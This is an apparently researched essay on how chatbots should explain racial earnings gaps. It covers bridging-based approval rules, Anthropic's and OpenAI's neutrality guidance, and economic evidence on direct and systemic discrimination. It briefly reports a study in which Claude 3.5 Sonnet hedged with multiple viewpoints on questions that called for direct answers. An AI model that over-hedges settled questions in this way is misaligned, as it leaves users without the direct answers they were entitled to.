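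Suppose 80% of people on the left and 40% of people on the right judge answer A fair, while the figures for answer B are 65% and 62%. B wins because 62% of its less satisfied side approve, compared with 40% of A's. B would still win if 95% of the left approved of A, even though A would then have the higher average (67.5% against 63.5%), because more approval from one side can't make up for low approval from the other.

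Stray also says that each side should approve at the same rate. Taken strictly, that would rank an answer with 30% approval from both sides above B, which can't be right. Ranking answers by the lower of their two approval rates avoids this problem and preserves the rule's purpose.

The rule makes a Wikipedia policy measurable. Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that all the main participants in a dispute will accept as an accurate account of their views. A developer could train a second model to predict the survey results and use its predictions in fine-tuning, much as developers already use reward models. Stray prefers the rule to training a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions, because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments from people who might find them convincing. The rule is based on the equal dignity of the people on each side, so it doesn't assume that their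 views are equally good.

The rule fails when many people on one side reject a documented fact. The Federal Housing Administration's 1938 underwriting manual, which anyone can read, recommended deed restrictions that kept people of other races from living in a neighbourhood. Suppose one answer states this plainly and gets 85% approval from the left and 45% from the right, because many on the right believe it never happened. Another answer says that "some historians allege" it and gets 60% and 58%, so the evasive answer wins under the rule.

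Stray expects the winning answer to be rigorous if the participants value accuracy, since they would object to missing evidence. That condition is doubtful on the topics where people most need a neutral answer. Stray would also leave out positions that are not "significant", roughly those that few people hold and that little depends on. This would exclude the flat-earth view from an answer about the shape of the earth, but not a false belief held by a third of the country. People who know how the rule works could also withhold their approval until the answer moves towards their view.

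The result also depends on how the surveyors define the sides. Adolph Reed and Walter Benn Michaels are on the left, but they think talk of racial disparities distracts from class. If the surveyors treated people who share that view as a third side, and only 20% of them approved of B, B's lowest score would fall from 62% to 20%, and B would lose to an answer that scored 58%, 57% and 50%. Stray accepts that the sides vary by issue and suggests finding them from data on how opinions cluster.

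A better way to use the rule is to settle the documented facts first, then use approval to choose among accurate answers. Conservatives are well placed to notice when a paragraph about family structure caricatures their views, and socialists can do the same for a paragraph about class, but neither group's approval is evidence about what a federal agency wrote in 1938.

### What the companies have written down

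Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six behaviours that the company wants from Claude on its own platforms. Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information;
- be accurate and comprehensive on any topic;
- make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks;
- try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking;
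- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views, and generally avoid unsolicited judgement or persuasion.

Anthropic uses the "Ideological Turing Test" to judge whether a description makes the best case for a view. A description passes if people who hold the view would recognise and support it. On the earnings question, a Marxist should recognise the class-based explanation, and a reader of Thomas Sowell should recognise the one based on prerequisites for success.

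Anthropic has also trained models towards character traits written in the first person. According to one, when a topic might involve biases, "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". This comes close to rejecting the argument that a chatbot should correct people's tendency to overlook institutions. Taken too far, the trait would stop Claude from correcting users' factual errors, so Claude's need to be accurate has to limit it.

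Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026 (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), repeats most of the list. Askell and Carlsmith write there that people across the political spectrum should "rightly" see Claude as fair. Stray's surveys measure only whether people see an answer as fair, but "rightly" means they must also be correct, so Claude would not meet this standard if it seemed fair only because it hid a fact that one side dislikes. Askell and Carlsmith also treat influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. A chatbot would probably fail that test if it quietly put structural causes first to correct its users' politics, or if it quietly left them out.

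OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums this up as permission to take a side when asked.

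The ban on inferring a preference matters because the new Spec also encourages the model to use past conversations as context. Suppose someone has spent weeks using ChatGPT to plan events for a racial justice group and then asks why Black Americans earn less. The model may use that history to judge how much the person already knows, but it should not lead with discrimination just because an activist would probably prefer that explanation. If the same user asks for a critical race theorist's explanation, the model should give one.

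OpenAI makes its weaker defaults easier to override. An earlier version of its Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

Neither company's rules specify which causes should come first. Stray argues that telling a model to be "objective" doesn't tell it what to do, since somebody still has to decide which true facts matter most. The rules are clearer about false statements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why American employers may legally pay Black workers less for the same job, the model should reply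 that the law forbids it.

Businesses can override much of this. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should generally accept different political defaults from an operator (a business that builds on Claude), within the constitution's other limits. Anthropic also lets API customers configure Claude to reflect their own values, subject to its usage policy. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer's instruction about perspective overrides a conflicting one from a user. A visitor to a think tank's website could therefore get a one-sided answer from a model that is balanced by default.

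OpenAI sets stricter limits on itself than on its customers. It promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise is among the "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports did not change in October.

### Sorting questions to avoid false balance

The strongest objection to a pluralist default is that listing a bad explanation can make it look respectable. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", and their tests suggest how it can happen. They thought their questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints about 69% of the time. The figure is rough because another model classified the answers and human checks produced only 75% agreement, but a cautious model can clearly overdo balance.

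A chatbot should decide what kind of question the user has asked before deciding how many views to give. Many questions about disparities combine several kinds, and the chatbot should separate them.

The chatbot should state documented facts without hedging. For example, employers and unions shut Black workers out of many jobs, and federal housing officials recommended racial restrictions. Adding a paragraph for people who doubt this would be false balance. So would hedging facts that suit the other side, such as the gap in average reading and maths scores or the federal ban on racial discrimination in hiring since the 1960s.

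How much of today's earnings gap comes from past exclusion is also a factual question, but researchers have not settled it. The chatbot should give a range of estimates and explain why they differ. Suppose, for illustration, that four credible studies put the share at 25%, 30%, 35% and 70%. The answer should say that three of the four fall between 25% and 35%, and explain what the outlying study did differently. Saying only "between 25% and 70%" would be accurate but would hide how closely those three agree, and saying "experts are divided" would be worse.

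**Moral judgement.** Whether the gap is unjust depends partly on what people owe one another. Iris Marion Young thought that ordinary lawful conduct could add up to an injustice, while others think an outcome is fair if the rules are fair and everybody follows them. No study of wages could settle this disagreement, so the chatbot should give the strongest case for each view. But some moral questions have a near-consensus. An answer about whether segregation was wrong doesn't need a paragraph defending segregation. The human-rights questions needed direct answers for the same reason.

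Policy remedies raise both causal and moral questions. Two people might agree that past exclusion accounts for a third of the gap and still disagree about reparations, because one thinks today's taxpayers owe nothing for it. They might also disagree because one expects better schools to close the gap faster, which is a question evidence could help answer. The chatbot should set out the disagreement and say which parts of it research could resolve.

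A Black electrician who asks for advice on getting a raise needs local pay data and a plan for the conversation with her manager. The chatbot can leave theories of the racial pay gap for later unless they affect what she can do.

A default answer to the earnings question could then be quite short:

> Employers, unions and government agencies excluded Black Americans from many jobs and neighbourhoods well into the 1960s. Researchers disagree about how much of today's gap comes from that history, how much from current discrimination, and how much from differences in schooling, skills, family circumstances and region. These causes overlap, because past exclusion shaped some of those differences. Estimates depend on what each study holds constant, and I can go through them. People who agree about the causes still disagree about remedies, which range from stricter enforcement of discrimination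 law to school reform, reparations, or help for everyone on low pay.

This answer partly addresses the worry of Fisher and colleagues that pluralist answers overload readers, because the user gets an outline and can ask for more. A real answer should include the main estimates, which this one only offers to provide.

Sorting is harder when a question is politically controversial but scientifically settled. Fisher and colleagues discuss using a decision tree, a fixed series of questions, to choose which of their techniques the model should use. They give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a case that such a tree handles badly. The model might list several views if the tree's first question is whether the topic is controversial, but it would simply answer yes if the first question is whether the evidence is conclusive. For questions about disparities too, the chatbot should check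 whether the evidence is conclusive before considering whether the topic is controversial.

Some questions have to be split into parts before anyone can classify them. "Is America systemically racist?" covers history, present causes and whether the country deserves a term of condemnation, and the answer also depends on how "systemically racist" is defined. A chatbot that answers yes or no makes all of those decisions for the user. Replying only that "people disagree" hides the parts for which there is good evidence.

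### Who decides which views are reasonable

Under every version of this default, someone has to exclude the unreasonable views. Rawls gives little help in identifying them. Fisher and colleagues note that he left "reasonable" vague, and he was mainly concerned with whether people would propose fair terms to one another and accept that others might honestly disagree. A person can do both and still believe a baseless theory about wages.

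Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. These tests can give opposite results. In the General Social Survey, about a quarter of respondents in 1977 said that Black Americans were worse off because they had less inborn ability to learn, and roughly a tenth said so in the 2010s. That explanation might have passed the agreement test in 1977 and perhaps still would, but it fails the evidence test because no study has established a genetic cause for the earnings gap. A chatbot should discuss the claim and its failings if a user asks about it, but should not list it by default alongside schooling and discrimination.

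The test for including a view should depend on the kind of question. For causal claims, the test should be evidence, including work by researchers who dispute the majority view. Popularity is a better guide on moral and policy questions, where a widely held view has a claim to inclusion even if most specialists reject it. The company's staff still have to decide which research is credible and how many supporters make a view significant, and they may share assumptions that none of them notices.

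Outside reviewers can catch some of these mistakes if the company chooses them for their views on the question being answered. A panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans could easily include nobody who thinks class matters more than race. For the earnings question, the company would do better to recruit supporters of each main explanation and ask them what the answer leaves out.

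## How much of a gap between groups structure explains

A chatbot that gives several explanations for the earnings gap should also tell the user how much of the gap each one accounts for. Economists have studied this question for decades, and they argue less about the data than about which people to treat as equally qualified. The same pay records can suggest a lot of discrimination or almost none, depending on that choice.

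### The size of the gap

The median Black full-time employee in the United States earned $1,012 a week in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of the median white employee's $1,261, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Black men earned 74.6% as much as white men, and Black women earned 87.4% as much as white women. The overall ratio was 78% a year earlier and 81% in the second quarter, according to the agency's *Median weekly earnings increased over the year* (2026), so a chatbot should say "about 80%" and not make much of the latest change.

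These figures leave out part-time workers, the self-employed and everyone without a job. The published gap can therefore narrow when low-paid Black workers lose their jobs, even though those workers are worse off.

The gap also grows with age. Among 16 to 24 year olds, Black men earned 94% as much as white men, but among those aged 25 to 54 they earned only 73% as much. These raw figures could mean that employers pass Black men over for promotion year after year. They could also mean that white men more often finish a degree, and that many future high earners are missing from the younger group's figures because they are still at college at 20.

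### Direct and systemic discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) gives a clear way to divide a gap between groups. It defines total discrimination as any difference in how equally qualified people from the two groups fare. Part of that difference is direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people with the same record differently because of their group. The rest is systemic discrimination, in which the decision-maker acts on records that differ between equally qualified people because of earlier discrimination.

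Suppose that applicants from groups A and B are equally able, but former employers write good references for more of the As.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a good reference | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a job with a good reference | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of a job without one | 20% | 20% |

The overall hiring rates are

A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

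and the gap is 0.17. To find the direct part, imagine that employers started treating B's applicants exactly as they treat A's applicants with the same references. B's hiring rate would rise to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Direct discrimination therefore accounts for 0.05 of the gap, and the remaining 0.12 is systemic.

But the calculation could equally well start with the references. If B's applicants had A's references and employers treated them as before, B's hiring rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. The systemic part would then be 0.09 and the direct part 0.08.

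Systemic discrimination explains either 71% or 53% of this gap, depending on which difference one removes first. The two calculations differ by 0.03, which is the extra 30% of applicants who would have good references multiplied by the 10-point penalty that B's applicants face when they have a good reference. That 0.03 exists only because both kinds of discrimination are present, so the data give no basis for assigning it to either. Bohren and colleagues also allow for averaging the two answers, which here gives 0.065 direct and 0.105 systemic, but the average is a convention.

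The example simply assumes that the applicants are equally able. In real life a researcher has to decide what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues illustrate how much depends on this with an invented case about cancer screening. A nurse takes each patient's history and writes up a file, and a doctor reads the file and decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists look for racial discrimination:

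- One gives Black and white patients identical files. The doctor recommends the test slightly less often for the white patients.
- Another has the patients tell the nurse identical histories. White patients now get the test slightly more often, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language.
- The last compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status. White patients get the test much more often, because Black patients less often know which relatives had cancer.

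All three have measured correctly. They started at different points, and each counted only the discrimination that happened after that point.

The choice of what to hold equal when comparing groups can also decide a lawsuit. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which Bohren and colleagues discuss in an earlier version of their paper, the company required a high school diploma for certain transfers. It applied the rule to everyone, so an economist who compared workers with equal schooling would have found no discrimination. But Black workers who could do the jobs were less likely to have the diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma was unrelated to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company.

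Systemic discrimination in this sense is a narrower concept than structural explanation. If a region's main factory closes and most of its workers were Black, the racial earnings gap may widen for a structural reason even if nobody ever discriminated.

### What matched applications measure

Researchers usually measure direct discrimination by sending employers made-up applications that are alike except for the name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran one of the largest such experiments, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Every job received four pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

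Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. On average, an applicant with a Black name would have to send about 109 applications to get as many replies as an applicant with a white name gets from 100.

Companies differed widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, of which about one is expected to be a false positive. Gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors and where a central office handled the calls. The statement "American employers discriminate against Black applicants" is therefore true on average but describes many large firms poorly.

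The study by Kline and colleagues measures direct discrimination, despite its title. They use "systemic" as American regulators do, to mean a pattern of discrimination with a broad impact across a company or industry. A chatbot searching for evidence of systemic discrimination could easily confuse such a pattern with the systemic part of the decomposition.

Other experiments have found larger penalties. Brandon, Holz and colleagues (2022) sent 35,000 applications around the time of three minimum-wage rises and found that, before the rises, applications with Black names were 19% less likely to get a callback. After the announcements, employers called back fewer applicants of both races, and the racial gap shrank by 80% for at least a year. Because the penalty can change over time, even a good experiment can't establish its size on its own.

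A callback gap is also not a measure of the wage gap. Kline and colleagues point out that the effect on wages would be smaller if only some firms discriminate and Black workers can avoid them, but larger if those firms pay best. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* reviews 12 experiments that followed applicants through to job offers and finds additional discrimination after the callback.

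However well these experiments are run, they measure only the direct part of discrimination, because the researchers choose what goes in the applications. With groups A and B, researchers would find a gap of 10 points if they gave every applicant a good reference, 5 points if they gave one to half of each group, and no gap if they gave one to nobody. They wouldn't learn from any of these experiments that real applicants from group B get fewer good references.

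To measure that part too, Bohren and colleagues ran a two-round experiment with car companies, the sector where Kline and colleagues had found the largest gap. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. With one line of relevant experience, the rates were 31% for white names and 27% for Black names, so a study of experienced applicants alone would have found only a small gap.

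But getting experience requires getting a first job. Hiring managers told the researchers that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, and the median area had eight openings. If someone applies for all eight and each application is independent, the chance of at least one offer is about 70% with a white name and 45% with a Black name. Fewer Black applicants would then reach the next round with experience. Bohren and colleagues modeled this process and estimated that about half of total discrimination in the second round was systemic. That share depends on the number of local openings, because few people of either race gain experience when there are hardly any, and almost everyone does when there are very many.

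The figure of one half applies to one sector, which the researchers chose because discrimination there is high, and it relies on managers' estimates of their own behaviour. Applying it to the whole American earnings gap would be a mistake.

Their other experiment is closer to the example with references. They had a language model write recommendation letters for identical résumés under men's and women's names. The letters differed in much the same way as letters written by people. One man "independently spearheaded" projects, while one woman "reliably developed" software. Then 296 hiring managers rated the candidates. Men with letters written for men got proposed wages 21% higher than women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, with only the names and pronouns changed, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Almost all the discrimination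 came through the letters, so a matched-application study would have missed it.

Telling employers about the problem may not solve it. In an experiment for the earlier version of the paper, managers learned that the Black applicants had less work experience because of discrimination, and still rated them lower.

### Test scores and wages

The best-known evidence that most of the gap arises before people start work comes from Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*. They used a survey that gave thousands of young Americans the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers reading and mathematics, in 1980. They included only people who were 18 or younger at the time, so that discrimination by employers or colleges could not have directly affected the scores. They then compared hourly wages in 1990 and 1991, when these people were in their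 late twenties.

Black men earned about 22% less than white men of the same age, but the gap was 7% among men with the same test score. Among women, the gap was 17%, and it disappeared when comparing those with the same test score. Holding years of schooling equal instead of test scores reduced the men's gap only to 18%.

Neal and Johnson answer the objection that the test might be biased by citing a National Academy of Sciences study, which compared soldiers' scores with their performance at hands-on tasks. Examiners broke the job of a Marine rifleman, for example, into 15 tasks and marked each step as done or not done. Black soldiers did no better than their scores predicted and, if anything, slightly worse. This is good evidence that the test measures useful skills, at least among people who enlist.

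Leaving out men without jobs causes a bigger problem. About 9% of the Black men and 2.5% of the white men had not worked recently. When Neal and Johnson included them, assuming they would have earned less than the typical man with their skills, the gap at the median rose to 30%, and holding test scores equal reduced it to 13%. They did not rely on the result for women because highly skilled white women may have been more able to afford to stay at home. If so, the wages of the white women who did work would make the racial gap look too small.

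Neal and Johnson conclude that the gap "primarily reflects a skill gap". They treat the score as a measure of what teenagers have learned and ask why Black teenagers had learned less, though people sometimes cite their conclusion as support for individual explanations. Differences in family background, such as how much parents could invest in their children, accounted for roughly a third of the difference in scores, and measures of the schools accounted for some of the rest. They also say that past and present discrimination against Black families affects what parents can invest. Their finding places most of the problem in childhood rather than the workplace, as Glenn Loury also does, but it doesn't establish whether the childhood causes are structural.

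Some critics think discrimination in the labour market could still explain the gap in scores. As Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov describe the objection in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* (2003), Black children and their parents may invest less in acquiring skills if they expect employers to reward those skills unfairly. Neal and Johnson had found that a higher score raised Black and white wages by about the same amount, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. An older study of Korean War draftees had found that skills paid off much less for Black men in 1964. Parents who remembered that labour market might have advised their children accordingly, and the survey has no data on what families expected.

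Lang and Manove (2006) make a more damaging criticism in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*. They found that Black men stay in education about 1.2 years longer than white men with the same test score. The extra schooling should earn them more than those white men, so even slightly lower pay needs explaining. When they compared men with the same score and the same schooling, a wage gap of about 15% returned.

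An extreme hypothetical case illustrates their reasoning. Employers pay every Black worker as though he had one year less education than he has, and Black students respond by staying in school for an extra year. A researcher who compares workers with equal test scores will find equal wages and conclude that there is no discrimination, although every Black worker needed an extra year of school to earn the same wage.

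Neal and Johnson had anticipated this and preferred not to hold schooling equal. They thought a year of school was a poor measure of skill, particularly if Black students attended worse schools. When they included schooling as a check, the men's gap was between 5% and 9%, depending on the method. Lang and Manove tested the point about worse schools by adding measures such as teachers' qualifications and dropout rates, and the gap they found hardly changed. Their wage data came from the late 1990s, when the men were older, which may explain part of the disagreement.

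| Study and group | Gap between workers of similar age | Also holding test scores equal | Holding scores and schooling equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and Johnson, employed men, 1990–91 | 22% | 7% | 5–9% |
| Neal and Johnson, including men without work | 30% | 13% | not estimated |
| Lang and Manove, men born after 1961, late 1990s | 30% | 10% | 15% |

The remaining 15% could come from skills that the test doesn't measure, and Lang and Manove do not claim that it is all discrimination. Their own theory, in which Black workers use education to prove their ability to sceptical employers, predicts that Black men will earn more than white men with the same score, but they don't.

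Skills can also come to matter more even if the skills themselves don't change. Thompson (2021), in *Human Capital and Black-White Earnings Gaps, 1966-2017*, compared three generations of men and found that education and test scores explained a growing part of the racial earnings gap. The share due to education doubled, according to NBER's *Changing Returns to Education and the Black-White Earnings Gap* (2021), although the difference in schooling stayed about the same. The price of skill changed instead. If one group has a year less schooling, the difference costs that group 5% in pay when each year of schooling adds 5%, and 10% when each year adds 10%.

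Most of the growth came through employment, because less skilled men became more likely to be out of work. Thompson attributes this to apparently race-neutral changes in the labour market. An economist could describe this result as "skills explain more of the gap than they used to", and a sociologist could describe it as "the economy changed in a way that hurt Black men".

### Choosing what to hold equal

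Comparing people who do the same job can hide a real gap. Neal and Johnson describe an earlier study by June O'Neill that used the same survey. Among young men with similar scores, schooling and locations, she found a racial gap of between 5% and 10%. The gap disappeared when she also held industry, occupation and work experience equal. Neal and Johnson object that discrimination can affect all three, so holding them equal may remove the effect a researcher is looking for.

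A hypothetical firm pays every manager $100,000 and every clerk $50,000. Managers make up 40% of group A's workers and 20% of group B's, and the rest are clerks. Group A therefore earns $70,000 on average and group B earns $60,000, even though the two groups earn the same within each job.

If the firm promotes A's workers ahead of equally qualified workers from B, the whole $10,000 gap is due to discrimination, and a researcher who compares managers with managers and clerks with clerks will miss it. But if the firm promotes everyone after fifteen years and B's workers are younger, none of the gap is due to discrimination, and a researcher who ignores length of service will attribute all of it to discrimination. The pay records are identical in the two cases. If B's workers have shorter service because the firm refused to hire them until recently, as General Motors did with Black women, comparing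 workers with equal service would also hide discrimination.

So no rule such as "control for everything" or "control for nothing" is safe, and the researcher has to know how people came to have the characteristic in question. As a rough illustration with real data, *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) puts the direct part of discrimination against Black workers at $2,230 a year and the total at $3,740, which leaves about $1,500, or 40%, as systemic. Calling that $1,500 systemic assumes that differences in education and employment result from unequal access. Someone who thinks those differences have other causes would accept the calculation but wouldn't call the $1,500 systemic discrimination.

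The same question arises over class in Britain. Sam Friedman, Daniel Laurison and Lindsey Macmillan reported to the Social Mobility Commission in 2017 that professionals from working-class families earned 17% less than colleagues from more affluent ones. Among people with the same education, occupation and experience, the difference was 7%. The 7% figure leaves out any effect of family background on who gets to a leading university or into the best-paid professions, while the 17% figure includes the effects of people's free choices, such as staying near home. Neither figure covers people whose background kept them from becoming professionals.

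### Parents' income and neighbourhoods

If class explained the whole racial gap in earnings, Black and white children from families with the same income should earn about the same as adults. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, using anonymised records covering nearly the whole American population from 1989 to 2015. They found that Black and white women whose parents had the same income had similar wages and employment rates, but Black men worked less and earned lower wages than white men whose parents had the same income.

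Class alone has trouble explaining the result for men, and several other theories have trouble explaining the result for women. If every employer penalised Black workers equally, women should be affected too, and if the cause were habits that Black families pass on to their children, it is hard to see why daughters would escape it. Neal and Johnson's concern about which women choose to work also applies here, but less strongly, because employment rates were similar too. A gap among women remains despite equal outcomes at equal parental income, because Black girls more often grow up in poor families.

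Something therefore affects Black men in particular, and where they grow up seems to be part of it. The few areas with small racial gaps tended to have little poverty, low racial bias among white residents and many Black fathers present. Black boys who moved to such areas did better the younger they were when they moved, which suggests that the areas themselves make a difference. Fewer than 5% of Black children grow up in such areas. Since low poverty, low bias and present fathers tend to occur together, Chetty and colleagues can't tell from comparing areas which matters most. A chatbot that mentioned only the racial bias or only the fathers would leave out part of the finding.

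Research on men whose fathers had the same economic status is partly consistent with this. Equitable Growth's *The persistence of earnings differences among white and black men* reports that education, parents' marital status and where the men grew up did not explain why Black men earned less, but accounting for test scores reduced the gap substantially. The finding about where the men grew up may conflict with that of Chetty and colleagues, unless the neighbourhood matters and the measure of location was too broad to capture it.

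### What an answer about earnings can state

A chatbot can say without hedging that Black full-time employees earn about 80% as much as white ones and that the gap is much larger among men. It can also say that some large employers still favour applicants with typically white names, and that differences in skills at the end of school account for a large part of the later wage gap between Black and white men.

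The chatbot should say that roughly 30% to 45% of the gap remains once skills are equal. Measured in logarithms, as economists usually do, the remainder is about 30% of the original gap in Neal and Johnson's main comparison of men, 38% when they include men without work, and 44% in Lang and Manove's comparison with schooling held equal. The chatbot should add that these figures come from men who are now in their sixties, and that the remainder doesn't measure discrimination, because it may include unmeasured skills and leaves out any discrimination that affected the test scores.

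No study supports a single percentage for structure as a whole, and researchers have traced only some of the causes of the test-score differences that may contribute to the gap. In Neal and Johnson's data, test scores account for about 70% of the wage gap among employed men, and family background accounts for about a third of the difference in scores. If those associations are causal, multiplying them suggests that roughly a quarter of the wage gap comes from the effect of measured family circumstances on skills. Nearly half comes from score differences that family background doesn't explain. Schools, neighbourhoods, expectations and individual effort could all contribute to that part, so a chatbot would be guessing if it called it all structural or all individual.

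## Which explanations chatbots give now

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often chatbots put structural causes first when users ask why one group does worse than another. The closest studies look at how models explain one person's success or failure, or at what models bring up in long interviews about identity. Many more studies test which political side a chatbot's answers favour.

These studies suggest that chatbots readily mention structural causes of American racial gaps and lean left on many policy questions, although most can argue either side on request. Some of the evidence suggests the opposite, and the studies fall well short of establishing what a chatbot tells someone who asks why Black Americans earn less.

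### Explaining one person's success or failure

Psychologists often sort the causes of success and failure into four kinds. Effort and ability are internal to the person, while luck and the difficulty of the task are external. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, used this scheme to test language models. They filled 400 templates about events in ten areas of life, such as education, sport and health care, with names that signal a person's gender, race, religion or nationality. This gave them about 140,000 prompts. For example, a model might be given the statement that Amina had failed her programming class and four reasons to choose from, one of each kind.

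They summarised the model's choice as

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck),

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that reason. If a model puts 50% on low effort, 20% on low ability, 20% on a hard course and 10% on bad luck, d is 0.4. A high d is flattering after a success and unflattering after a failure.

Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three main models, mostly attributed both successes and failures to difficulty and luck. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B most often cited effort.

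Raj and colleagues report mixed results across groups, though they conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. When a prompt mentioned only one person, the models mostly gave external reasons for both Black men and white men. They gave more internal reasons for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. They also often blamed French, German and Japanese people for their own failures. Adding a second person to the story led Qwen to give people less personal credit for success, especially East Asians, and led Aya and Llama to give them more.

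The bigger problem for the earnings question is that the list of reasons includes no institutions. A hard exam and bad luck are external to Amina, but if her college had no qualified programming teacher, the model could not choose that as the reason. The test also concerns individual outcomes, which is like asking who got the only A on a curved exam instead of why there was only one. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list restricts the explanations models can give, and they plan to let models write their own.

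The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure racial attitudes, is more relevant. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reprints its eight items. One item attributes Black disadvantage to people "not trying hard enough", and another to generations of slavery and discrimination. A model's ratings of those two items would indicate which explanation it agrees with when prompted, but not whether it would bring up either one unasked. A model could strongly agree with the item about slavery and still start its answer to the earnings question with education.

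### What chatbots brought up in interviews

In November 2024, Dunivin and colleagues interviewed five chatbots through their public websites and let them answer in their own words. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, a DeepSeek reasoning model, and two versions of Claude 3. The interviewer began by saying he wanted to talk about how "sociocultural schemas", or shared cultural expectations, influence people. He then asked five to ten follow-up questions in each interview that the researchers analysed.

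The chatbots repeatedly attributed group differences to history and institutions, even though the interviewer had asked about neither. GPT-4o traced the racial wealth gap to slavery, Jim Crow laws, and discrimination in housing and work. Claude 3 Opus said that gaps in school performance and careers often reflect discrimination and systemic inequities more than "essential capabilities". DeepSeek's model offered such explanations less often and seldom connected them to history.

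Such explanations are compatible with the Claude 3 models' early insistence on treating each person as a unique individual, which Claude 3 Opus softened after the interviewer suggested that gender might matter when teaching mathematics. That insistence concerns how to treat a user, so it is poor evidence that the models attributed group disparities to individual factors. A chatbot could refuse to infer anything from a user's race and still cite discrimination first when the same user asks why earnings differ between groups.

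The systemic explanations are better evidence, but they show only that these models could readily give them. "Sociocultural schemas" is a sociologist's phrase, and it may well prompt a model to give the kind of answer that seems wanted. Claude 3 Opus also compared discrimination with a weak alternative, "essential capabilities". Few economists attribute career gaps to those, while many attribute part of the gaps to skills people did or didn't learn at school. Dunivin and colleagues read the transcripts for themes and did not count how often each kind of cause came up. The models are also several generations old.

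A study of environmental problems found nearly the opposite. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, a University of British Columbia researcher describes asking four chatbots the same questions about nine environmental challenges, including what caused them. He and his students argue that the answers obscured the responsibility of powerful organisations, ignored marginalised communities, and favoured cautious, incremental solutions. That criticism depends on how much blame the powerful deserve, which other researchers might judge differently. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that chatbots explain everything structurally. They may have learned to cite Jim Crow as a contributor to the wealth gap without learning to consider who holds power in other cases.

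### Which political side the answers favour

Tests of political lean are more common. They are relevant to the earnings question because Americans on the left blame discrimination for racial gaps more often than those on the right do.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Elon Musk's promises of unbiased output.

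Some of the slant came from what the answers left out. Asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because execution gives nobody a second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor whether the penalty deters murder. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides. People found such answers less biased and higher in quality.

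Hall accepts that a correct answer may seem slanted. The agreement between Republicans and Democrats makes this a less likely explanation for the overall result, especially on questions such as the death penalty, where the dispute is mostly about values.

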